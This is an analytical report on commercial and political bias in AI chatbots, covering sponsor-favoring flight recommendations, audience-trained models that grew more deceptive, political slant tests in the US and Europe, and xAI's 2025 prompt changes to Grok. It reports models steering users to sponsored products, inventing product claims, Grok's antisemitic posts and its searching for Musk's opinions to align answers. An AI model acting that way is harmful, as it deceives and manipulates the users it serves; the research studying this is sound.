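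In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5. The model recommended the expensive flight 10 to 15 percent of the time to users with $500 and about 90 percent of the time to users with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed these rates by only a few percentage points. The model seems to have favored sponsors as requested unless the user clearly couldn't afford the flight, rather than calculating what the company would earn.

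Rewording the sponsorship request made no significant difference. Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to serve only the customer. Even then, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90 percent of the time, so a company can't assume that one line in a system prompt will protect its customers.

Users avoided sponsored recommendations more successfully in Maier and colleagues' tests, where they added a short request for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47 percent to 1 percent across ten open models, and from 53 percent to zero across two OpenAI models. Much of that effect probably comes from asking for the cheapest flight, which leaves the model little to decide. Users also have to suspect a problem before they would make the request.

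The exact percentages are uncertain because both studies used a language model to classify the replies about flights. Maier and colleagues found that the sponsored rate for one set of replies was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on which model classified them. The payday-loan result is more certain because they counted lenders' names and similar phrases instead. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted such loans in all 200 trials.

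These tests show how models behave when a company asks them to favor sponsors. OpenAI says it does not do this in ChatGPT. The tests are more directly relevant to travel sites and shops that run their own assistants. Wu and colleagues influenced the models only through prompts. A company that rewarded sales during training might get stronger effects, as an earlier experiment suggests.

### Training models to win an audience

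In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini commented on them and said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. A second method also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

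They tested the results on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked each message against the original product description, biography or article. Human reviewers mostly agreed with its judgments on a small sample. The table gives results for the second method.

| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Messages with misrepresentation or disinformation, before and after |
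|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model invented a silicone case for a product whose description mentioned no silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama.

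The increases look larger as percentages than as counts. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 percent, or about 32 extra posts in 1,024. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14 percent, or about three extra pitches. Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more contests, so popularity and accuracy did not always conflict.

### How well a simulated audience represents a real one

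El and Zou checked their sales result with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to the 55.9 percent among simulated customers. El and Zou did not run the same check for voters or social media users.

The participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, but they didn't buy anything. A real customer who receives a case made of the wrong material can return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller. El and Zou accept that real users may know things that a simulated audience doesn't, and may punish made-up claims. Their experiment rewards persuasion with no later check on the truth, so it leaves out the risk to reputation that is supposed to keep companies accurate.

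The results also depend on how the researchers build the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters' biographies with demographic details such as age, income and education, the trained models still won more contests and still produced more misrepresentation in sales and more populism in campaigns. Disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average, and in social media posts it fell in three of four cases.

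### From commercial bias to political slant

These two studies are direct evidence of commercial bias, meaning a tendency to favor whatever earns the company money. Wu and colleagues gave models a commercial motive and measured their recommendations, and El and Zou rewarded sales pitches that won customers. Neither study measured whether advertising slants a chatbot's political answers.

El and Zou's election task comes closest, but its models wrote campaign statements for candidates. People expect a campaign statement to be one-sided, but they may take a chatbot's answer about a tax plan as impartial. The task still suggests that training on an audience's approval can make political writing less truthful, which would matter if a developer trained its chatbot to maximize the time people spend with it.

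Even then, the slant need not favor one party. A chatbot trained to hold attention could flatter each user's politics, while companies that advertise to both parties' voters might prefer that it avoid politics. Advertising revenue once helped newspapers become independent of parties in a similar way. Researchers could look for such effects in ChatGPT, because some of its users see ads and others don't. They could ask the same model the same political questions on Go, which shows ads, and on a plan without ads, then repeat the test as OpenAI's advertising grows.

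## How balanced chatbots are, and whether users reward balance

If selling to everyone pushes companies toward balance, the effect should show in the answers a chatbot gives when it has no information about the user's politics. In tests on American politics, these default answers mostly lean left. European tests tend to find a weaker lean or none. OpenAI's models have ranked as either the most one-sided or the most balanced of the leading chatbots, depending on the test.

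### Default answers on American politics

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six chatbots a set of political questions. It sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives full results for four of the six.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
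|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro argued only from the left in 70 percent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades. Gemini gave both sides even when asked whether the United States should conquer new territory by force, and was the only model to offer an argument in favor.

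GPT-5.5's one answer with only right-leaning arguments made up 3 percent of its total, so the test must have had only about 30 questions. Grok's 40 and 33 percent therefore differ by about two questions, too few to show that Grok leans left overall. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is much too large to be due to chance.

The Post's categories show whose arguments appear in an answer, but not how much weight each side gets. The Post also treats every question as having two respectable sides. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so a two-sided answer could be less accurate than a one-sided one.

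Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 analysis for the Financial Times measured how whole conversations with chatbots shifted users' political positions. Chatbots discussed 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users. Half of these users had political views modeled on those of real Americans, and the rest gave no hint of their politics. According to Hvylya, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model nudged users toward center-left positions by similar amounts, while Grok nudged them toward the center-right. A center-left chatbot moved most users slightly left but moved far-left users toward the center.

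Gemini therefore looks balanced by the Post's measure and center-left by Burn-Murdoch's. The results may differ because an answer can include both sides and still make one sound more convincing, or because the two tests used different versions of Gemini. Burn-Murdoch's test used simulated users, so the size of the nudge on real people is uncertain.

Two further tests mostly found bias in the same direction. In Forum AI's audit of news answers, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favored the left, while Grok's mostly favored the right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). On the political quizzes Brookings used, the mainstream chatbots scored left of center when they answered, but Gemini always refused and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Grok had moved to the right on one quiz since an earlier researcher's test, but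 the other quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal".

A company's place in these rankings can change quickly. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four measures, including how closely a model's phrases resembled those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress and how warmly it wrote about politicians on each side. All 20 chatbots leaned left, and the two most slanted were versions of Google's Gemini 1.5. By June 2026, a later Gemini was the most balanced model in the Post's test.

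Rozado also tested versions of several models that had not yet been trained to hold conversations. These versions leaned left much less, which suggests that the later training added to the slant, although the text they produce is often incoherent and therefore hard to score.

### A test before the Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models in Swedish before the September 2026 parliamentary election. They took 97 policy proposals from popular online guides that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. The proposals ranged from adopting the euro to deporting dual citizens. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts, and gave each task a neutral, a favorable and an unfavorable wording. This produced 24,717 prompts per model and about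 148,000 in all.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each text on a five-step scale from entirely supportive of the proposal to entirely opposed, with a separate category for refusals, which made up less than 1 percent of the texts. Two people were due to check a sample of 540 classifications, but they had not finished when the paper appeared.

With neutral wording, most of GPT's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals. The same was true of Gemini on 43, Claude on 31, the French company Mistral's model on 22, DeepSeek on 11 and Grok on 9. Grok was the most one-sided, and on 50 proposals most of its texts contained only support.

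The researchers also compared each model's average position with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, a center-left party and the country's largest, but none of the differences between parties was statistically reliable. Grok was almost equally close to the Moderates, the main center-right party. Grok took more conservative positions than the other models on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), it averaged +1.2 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged about zero.

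Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as evidence of neutrality. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, says most of the companies seem to aim for fairly neutral and inoffensive texts, which is what the market argument predicts. But two features of the method may make the models look more centrist than they are.

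The way the study measures distance from a party affects which party a neutral model appears closest to. The study codes every party as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, never as zero. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score zero on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's views. The closest party would be the one with the mildest views, whether on the left or the right. GPT comes close to this case because it wrote many neutral texts.

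The models also tended to support whatever was proposed. None of them wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals when the wording was neutral. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a demand of two parties on the right, though few voters would support both.

The wording of the prompts may have encouraged models to support proposals as written, because the paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that supports both left-wing and right-wing proposals will end up in the political middle even if each of its texts is one-sided. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that supporting a proposal as written is not the same as having an ideology.

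### Why OpenAI's models looked so different in the two tests

OpenAI's model gave almost entirely left-leaning arguments in the Post's test but was the most neutral of the six models tested in Sweden. The tests differed in nearly every respect.

| | Washington Post | Swedish study |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | American | Swedish |
| OpenAI's model | GPT-5.5 | GPT Chat Latest, in the version of May 5, 2026 |
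| Material | About 30 political questions | 107 policy proposals, each with 77 writing tasks |
| Task | Answer a question | Write an essay, speech, post or similar text |
| What counts as balanced | Arguments from both sides | Text that is descriptive, unclear or roughly even |
| Result for OpenAI | 17% of answers balanced | Most texts neutral on 72% of proposals |

Part of the gap comes from scoring. The Swedish study counts a text that only explains a proposal as neutral, even if it contains no arguments. But scoring can't explain the whole gap. If GPT had argued as one-sidedly in Swedish as GPT-5.5 did for the Post, the classifier would have marked many of its texts as entirely supportive or entirely opposed. There were only two proposals on which most of GPT's texts were entirely supportive, and none on which most were opposed.

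The task probably matters too, since a chatbot asked whether to abolish the death penalty is being prompted to take a side, while one asked for a policy brief can describe the issue without doing so. This is consistent with Timoneda's finding that, in conversations about abortion, GPT-5.5 gave its own view in 93 percent of its answers after the user had pressed for one.

Still, asking for an essay doesn't guarantee a neutral one. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) had 27 models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a quiz that scores economic and social views from −10 (left or liberal) to +10 (right or authoritarian). GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored −6.2 on economics and −6.3 on social questions, among the furthest left of the 27.

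Country seems to matter more than the writing format. Bruinsma and colleagues report that an earlier study used similar writing tasks on American issues and found that every model leaned toward the Democrats. They suggest that Swedish politics is further left, so an answer that sounds left-wing in the United States may be ordinary in Sweden. Timoneda describes a similar pattern in a Swiss test, where most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real referendums.

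The language of a prompt may itself affect the answer. Timoneda also cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave significantly different answers about abortion when the question was in Swedish or Polish. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which applies an Anthropic test to prompts in different languages, reports that a model's neutrality varies with the language.

The tests also used different versions of OpenAI's model, but that can't explain the difference in results generally, because DeepSeek V4 Pro took part in both. It argued only from the left in 70 percent of its American answers, yet showed no reliable preference for any Swedish party. The version may still matter for OpenAI, and researchers could check by giving GPT-5.5 the same questions in both languages and both formats.

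Sweden is not typical of all of Europe. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave several popular models a candidate-matching quiz from the 2022 election and found them centrist or left of center. When the researchers asked the chatbots whom to vote for, they tended to favor certain parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

A chatbot can also treat parties unequally because it has less information about some of them. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how well models convey the positions of German and Dutch parties. In the basic test, models scored between 94 and 99 percent for every German party. The gaps between parties grew when the information was vague, contradictory or missing. Across all conditions, the best-treated and worst-treated parties were 4.7 percentage points apart for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Alibaba's Qwen. With the information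 missing, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others. Most of these gaps came from unfaithful or overconfident answers, and biased language contributed little. In such cases, making a chatbot more accurate would also make it more neutral.

### How developers test their own chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The immigration questions include one with a complaint about "racist border militarization", one about the border's role in security and the economy, and one with the claim that the country "is being invaded".

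GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint on political grounds
- echoing and amplifying the user's political language
- presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own
- covering one side of an issue on which several views are legitimate
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The earlier models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. All the models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but did worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. The test leaves out answers that rely on web search.

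Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. A model counts as even-handed if it helps equally well with both, and fails if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

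Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. In April 2026, two newer Claude models scored 95 and 96 percent, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, discusses the company's own test but gives no scores for newer models.

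Two months after Anthropic's update, the Post found that 43 percent of answers by the next Claude Opus model contained only left-leaning arguments. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A chatbot that writes equally good essays for both parties on request can still favor one when someone asks it a plain question. Anthropic's test includes some opinion questions, but most of its prompts are requests to argue, write or analyze from a given side. The models in the Swedish study also did well at arguing an assigned side. Between 83 and 93 percent of their texts supported a proposal when they were told to support it, and at least 97 percent opposed it when they were told to oppose it.

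OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with outside tests. OpenAI measured less bias in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, but in Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's essay test, GPT-5 mini scored much further left than GPT-4o, which scored −0.4 on economics and −3.2 on social questions. GPT-5 mini is smaller than the models OpenAI tested, and a Political Compass score measures the position a model takes, while OpenAI's score also covers tone and refusals.

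A company that tests its own chatbot chooses the questions, the definition of bias, the grader and which results to publish. OpenAI says it built its test to train models as well as evaluate them, and a model trained for a test can improve on it without improving as much elsewhere. Brookings complains that OpenAI gives outsiders no way to reproduce its work.

Anthropic's test is easier to check, because the company published the prompts and the grading instructions. It also reported slightly higher scores for two rivals than for its own models. When GPT-5 graded a sample in place of Claude, the two agreed on 92 percent of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. But two language models can agree because they were trained on much of the same text, which could lead both to place the political center in the same spot.

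Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the graders also applied the rules differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most on Llama 4.

The conditions in Anthropic's comparison were also unequal, because Claude had its usual system prompt, which tells it to treat political topics even-handedly, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. It has since begun working with three outside organizations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

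The companies evidently consider a reputation for slant harmful enough to spend money on measuring slant. This gives some support to the market argument, but the government was also an audience for the tests. Both appeared within four months of a presidential order against "woke" AI in government purchasing, and the companies wanted to sell to the government.

### What users say they prefer

Customers can react only to the slant they notice, which may differ from what a company measures. The public probably perceives more bias than OpenAI's results suggest, according to *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), for which Axios interviewed the company's researchers.

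In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers on 18 of the 30 questions. Harrison reports that Republicans perceived such a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Respondents saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. Musk's xAI came second, although it advertises its models as unbiased. On average, respondents' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral.

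Westwood and his colleagues then told models to take a neutral stance and showed people the new answers. On the death penalty, a Google model's answer acknowledged uncertainty and included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that the states remain divided. An Alibaba model's answer, produced without that instruction, had called for abolition and left out victims' families and deterrence. People found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more likely to say they would consider using the model that produced them.

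This is the most direct evidence that users want balance, and it contrasts with the experiments in which people rated flattering answers highly. But people in those experiments were judging replies about their own behavior, real or imagined, while the survey participants were judging texts written for a general audience on topics such as school vouchers. The survey also showed the answers next to a question about slant, which may have made participants care about it more than usual.

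The preference for neutral answers may partly be a preference for agreement. People saw most of the original answers as left-leaning, so making the answers neutral moved them closer to Republicans' views and further from Democrats'. Republicans could prefer the neutral versions for that reason alone. Democrats who preferred them would be giving up some agreement for balance, so Democrats' ratings are a better test of whether users value balance. Those ratings need to be reported separately, because an average over both parties hides them. In a stronger experiment, researchers would also offer each participant an answer slanted toward their own side and check whether they still chose the neutral one.

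Hall has also suggested that companies could offer several models with different political leanings, so that nobody feels a single company is imposing its values on everyone. But he worries about users choosing an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

### Whether customers switch

People can say they would consider using a model without giving anything up, but switching means losing a familiar product and perhaps its memory of past conversations. None of the studies above tracked whether customers left a chatbot they considered slanted.

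Many users may rarely see a political answer. OpenAI applied its grading method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. It says the figure is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions.

The figure is a poor measure of how biased the political answers are, because it also depends on how many responses concern politics. If one response in 100 did, fewer than 1 percent of the political answers would be biased, but if only one in 5,000 did, up to half could be. Even if OpenAI's grader marked 80 percent of answers to questions like the Post's as biased, the estimate would still hold as long as such questions made up fewer than one in 8,000 responses.

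A typical customer has little reason to cancel over politics and will usually care more about the quality of a chatbot's code or letters. But even rare biased answers can damage a company if they become news. If only 0.01 percent of a billion responses were biased, there would still be 100,000 of them, and a screenshot of one may be enough to cause a scandal.

Google had such a scandal in February 2024, when Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, including of Nazis, the American Founding Fathers and nineteenth-century senators. Brookings says the cause may have been an overcorrection for racial bias in training. Conservatives accused the company of a "woke" agenda, and within days Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. The episode shows that a public outcry can change a product fast, but not that it drives customers away for good, since Gemini later became one of the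 most widely used chatbots. Faults are also easier to spot in pictures than in text.

The growth of the two largest chatbots doesn't show whether users reward balance. People saw more slant in OpenAI's models than in any others in 2025, and GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided model in the Post's test a year later. ChatGPT's weekly users still more than doubled between April 2025 and December 2026. Slant evidently didn't prevent that growth, but ChatGPT might have grown faster without it.

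Gemini, which people perceived as the least slanted in 2025, gained users quickly over the following year. This growth may partly be a reward for balance, as the market argument would suggest, but Google also released better models in that time and can promote Gemini through its search engine and phone software. To isolate the effect of slant, a company would have to give a random group of users more balanced political answers, change nothing else and count how many stayed. OpenAI and Google could do this with the kind of A/B test companies use for other changes.

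Some evidence suggests that Democrats and Republicans already choose different chatbots. Burn-Murdoch used polling data on each party's preferred AI platforms to match simulated users with chatbots. These preferences could reflect the chatbots' answers or people's opinions of their owners. For example, a Republican may pick Grok because of Musk, without having compared its answers with other chatbots'.

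Openly partisan chatbots don't reliably give slanted answers, though they should be the clearest test of whether people will choose a slant that suits them. Gab's Arya did give slanted answers in the Brookings quizzes. It answered almost every question conservatively, and its Pew quiz result was the most right-wing category, "faith and flag conservative". Asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or didn't answer.

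In the Post's test, however, half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, twelve times as many as contained only right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, or it may have trained Arya to pick conservative options in a quiz without changing the arguments in its written answers. Truth Search, which runs on Perplexity's technology, leaned left even in the quizzes.

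A conservative may therefore give up on one of these products because it is badly made or not conservative enough, and customers who buy it may be supporting a company whose politics they share. Sales, whether low or high, would not prove whether people want balance or slant.

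## Owners' preferences and deliberate steering

The owner of a chatbot company may want the public to believe certain things, and may accept some lost sales in return. The market argument leaves this out, because it is based on the assumption that the company wants as many customers as possible. Newspapers and television stations have long had owners with political views, and the evidence on how much those views affect coverage differs between the two.

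### Owners of newspapers and television stations

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured the slant of 433 American daily newspapers in 2005. They looked for phrases that one party in Congress used far more often than the other. Republicans that year said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They rated a newspaper as more Republican the more its news stories used the Republicans' phrases.

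Gentzkow and Shapiro found that readers' politics explained about 20 percent of the variation in newspapers' slant. Owners explained about 4 percent, which could be due to chance, and most of the variation had other causes. Newspapers with the same owner still differed in line with the politics of their cities, and owners' political donations did not predict how their newspapers leaned. Gentzkow and Shapiro also estimated the slant that would have earned each newspaper the most money, and on average the newspapers were close to it.

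A change of owner clearly affected local television news. Sinclair Broadcast Group, which requires its stations to carry certain conservative commentary, bought 14 stations in September 2017, ten of which had their own news programs. Compared with other stations in the same markets, their coverage of national politics then moved right by about one standard deviation, a large shift relative to the usual differences among American stations. They also gave national politics about a quarter more airtime, mostly by reducing coverage of local politics.

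Ratings at the new stations fell slightly after these changes, though the drop could be due to chance, and stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had ratings about one percentage point below their competitors'. Sinclair could probably afford lower ratings because it saves money by making one political segment for many stations. People also watch local news for the weather, crime and sports, so many of them put up with politics they dislike.

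A chatbot company is more like Sinclair than like a newspaper chain. A chain that forced one political line on all its papers would have lost readers in some cities, so it had good reason to let each paper follow its own market. A chatbot developer trains one model for everybody, and a user who dislikes its political answers may keep using it for coding. Gentzkow and Shapiro also averaged over many owners, most of whom may not have wanted to change their papers' politics. There are only a few large chatbots, so one determined owner can have a large effect.

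The comparison is weaker on cost, because Sinclair saved money by producing its political coverage centrally, while a chatbot company saves nothing by slanting its answers. Its owner therefore has to want the slant for its own sake.

### How a developer can steer

The easiest way to steer a chatbot is to change a line of its system prompt. Developers can also change the prompt to reduce a slant, as in the survey Harrison describes.

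A system prompt is hard to limit to one topic, because a line that the developer wrote for one kind of question is present in every conversation. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, warns in Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. A system prompt also doesn't change the model itself, so a business that builds its own product on the model may never use the instructions the developer wrote for the public chatbot.

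Training takes longer but changes the model itself. In early 2023, David Rozado, whose measurements of political slant came up earlier, turned an OpenAI model into "RightWingGPT" for less than $300. He used fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. The $300 covered only this last step, since OpenAI had already paid for the expensive initial training. Rozado later made a left-leaning model and one meant to reduce polarization.

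Gab and Truth Social have since released chatbots that Brookings describes as attempts to counter the liberal bias of mainstream ones. The mixed results of Gab's chatbot, Arya, suggest that training a model for this purpose does not reliably make it argue like a conservative.

A developer can also steer a chatbot by writing guidelines that tell raters to score some political answers higher than others. This can affect tone and emphasis across thousands of subjects, and users never see the guidelines. But the developer can't fully control what the model learns from feedback, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o flatter users.

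Developers of chatbots that search the web can also steer answers by controlling the sources. Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall's work on Japan's 2026 election shows that sources can strongly affect a chatbot's answers even when nobody seems to have planned it. They gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI descriptions of invented voters and asked which party each voter should choose, collecting 36,300 responses. When the descriptions included no policy views, three of the five models often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party. When the voters had left-leaning views, recommendations for the Japanese Communist Party rose sharply, and the party's positions were not distinctive enough to explain the rise.

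The researchers traced the pattern to the pages the models cited, according to Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center, APARC. Japan's Communist Party publishes its newspaper, Akahata, on an open website, while the country's major news organizations use technical barriers against AI search tools. A developer could presumably produce a similar effect deliberately by changing which sites its search tool can reach. But controlling a chatbot's sources does not always determine the political slant of its answers, as Truth Social's chatbot showed.

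Filters are the most precise tool in one respect, because a developer can block a name or a phrase and leave other answers alone. But they use computing time on every message and can block harmless answers by mistake. Filters can remove an answer but can't be used to argue for a view, so they are better suited to a government that wants to suppress a subject than to an owner who wants to persuade people.

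### Grok in 2025

xAI launched Grok in November 2023. According to Czopek, Musk saw it as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. xAI describes its aims as political neutrality and being "maximally truth-seeking". If other chatbots lean left, as most tests on American politics find, moving Grok to the right could simply correct an error. It would count as steering only if the aim was something other than the best answer, such as agreement with Musk.

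In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network, and saw that its displayed reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

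Early on May 14, someone changed the prompt for the Grok account that answers questions on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. Musk and President Trump were promoting that claim at the time, although there is no evidence that South Africa has organized killings of white farmers. The attempt was clumsy because Grok raised the subject where it was irrelevant, and in a reply that Czopek quotes, it also wrote that South African officials and courts had called the claim "imagined".

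xAI blamed an unauthorized change that had bypassed its review process, but it did not say who was responsible, according to Neowin. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised stricter checks on changes and a team to watch for bad answers at all hours, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In the same month, Grok expressed doubt about how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the prompt change was to blame.

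Musk openly directed the next changes. In June, a user on X complained that Grok had described right-wing violence in the United States as deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. He also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use as training data. The replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Training on such replies without checking them would make a chatbot less accurate as well as more slanted.

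Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added lines to Grok's prompt telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Users soon complained of a renewed tilt to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took Grok offline, apologized and removed the line about political incorrectness. Musk in effect blamed sycophancy, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

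xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, and users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The published prompt contained no such instruction. It asked for sources representing all sides, according to The Decoder. xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, was that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own. It therefore looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Willison (2025) also found the line that xAI added to stop this, which requires answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

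### How far the changes moved Grok's answers

The New York Times measured the effect of these prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had used at different times. This recreated Grok's earlier behavior and let them compare versions on the same questions.

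By July 11, xAI's updates to Grok had moved more than half of its answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025). xAI could therefore shift Grok's overall position in a few weeks without controlling the direction on each subject.

Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the May version of Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the July prompt, Grok answered that data suggested the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The answer that had annoyed Musk was about how deadly the violence was, not the number of incidents, so it doesn't strictly contradict the July answer. Still, the change followed Musk's complaint, and The Decoder mentions no new evidence behind it.

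In another case, a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, a longstanding concern of his, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Better evidence could not have settled which answer was right, so the change brought Grok closer to Musk's opinion without making it more accurate.

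xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. On the same questions, it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Matthews had doubted that a company could practically serve businesses and the public with such different models, but xAI came close to doing so with a few lines of text, at least as far as political slant is concerned.

xAI changed its approach again on July 15, 2025, when it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. It has released several new models since then, and the tests described in earlier sections suggest a lasting but uneven shift to the right, for example on abortion and migration.

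Yet almost a year after Musk's fixes, Grok still argued only from the left slightly more often than only from the right in The Washington Post's test of June 2026. It also did not reliably repeat Musk's claims, as its answers about Renee Good showed. Grok learned from much of the same text as other chatbots, which probably limits how far instructions can shift its answers.

### What happened to Grok's users and contracts

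Grok kept growing after the scandals of 2025. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports that monthly users of Grok features rose from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to about 117 million in March 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns Grok. The count may include many people who use Grok because it is built into X, without having chosen it over another chatbot.

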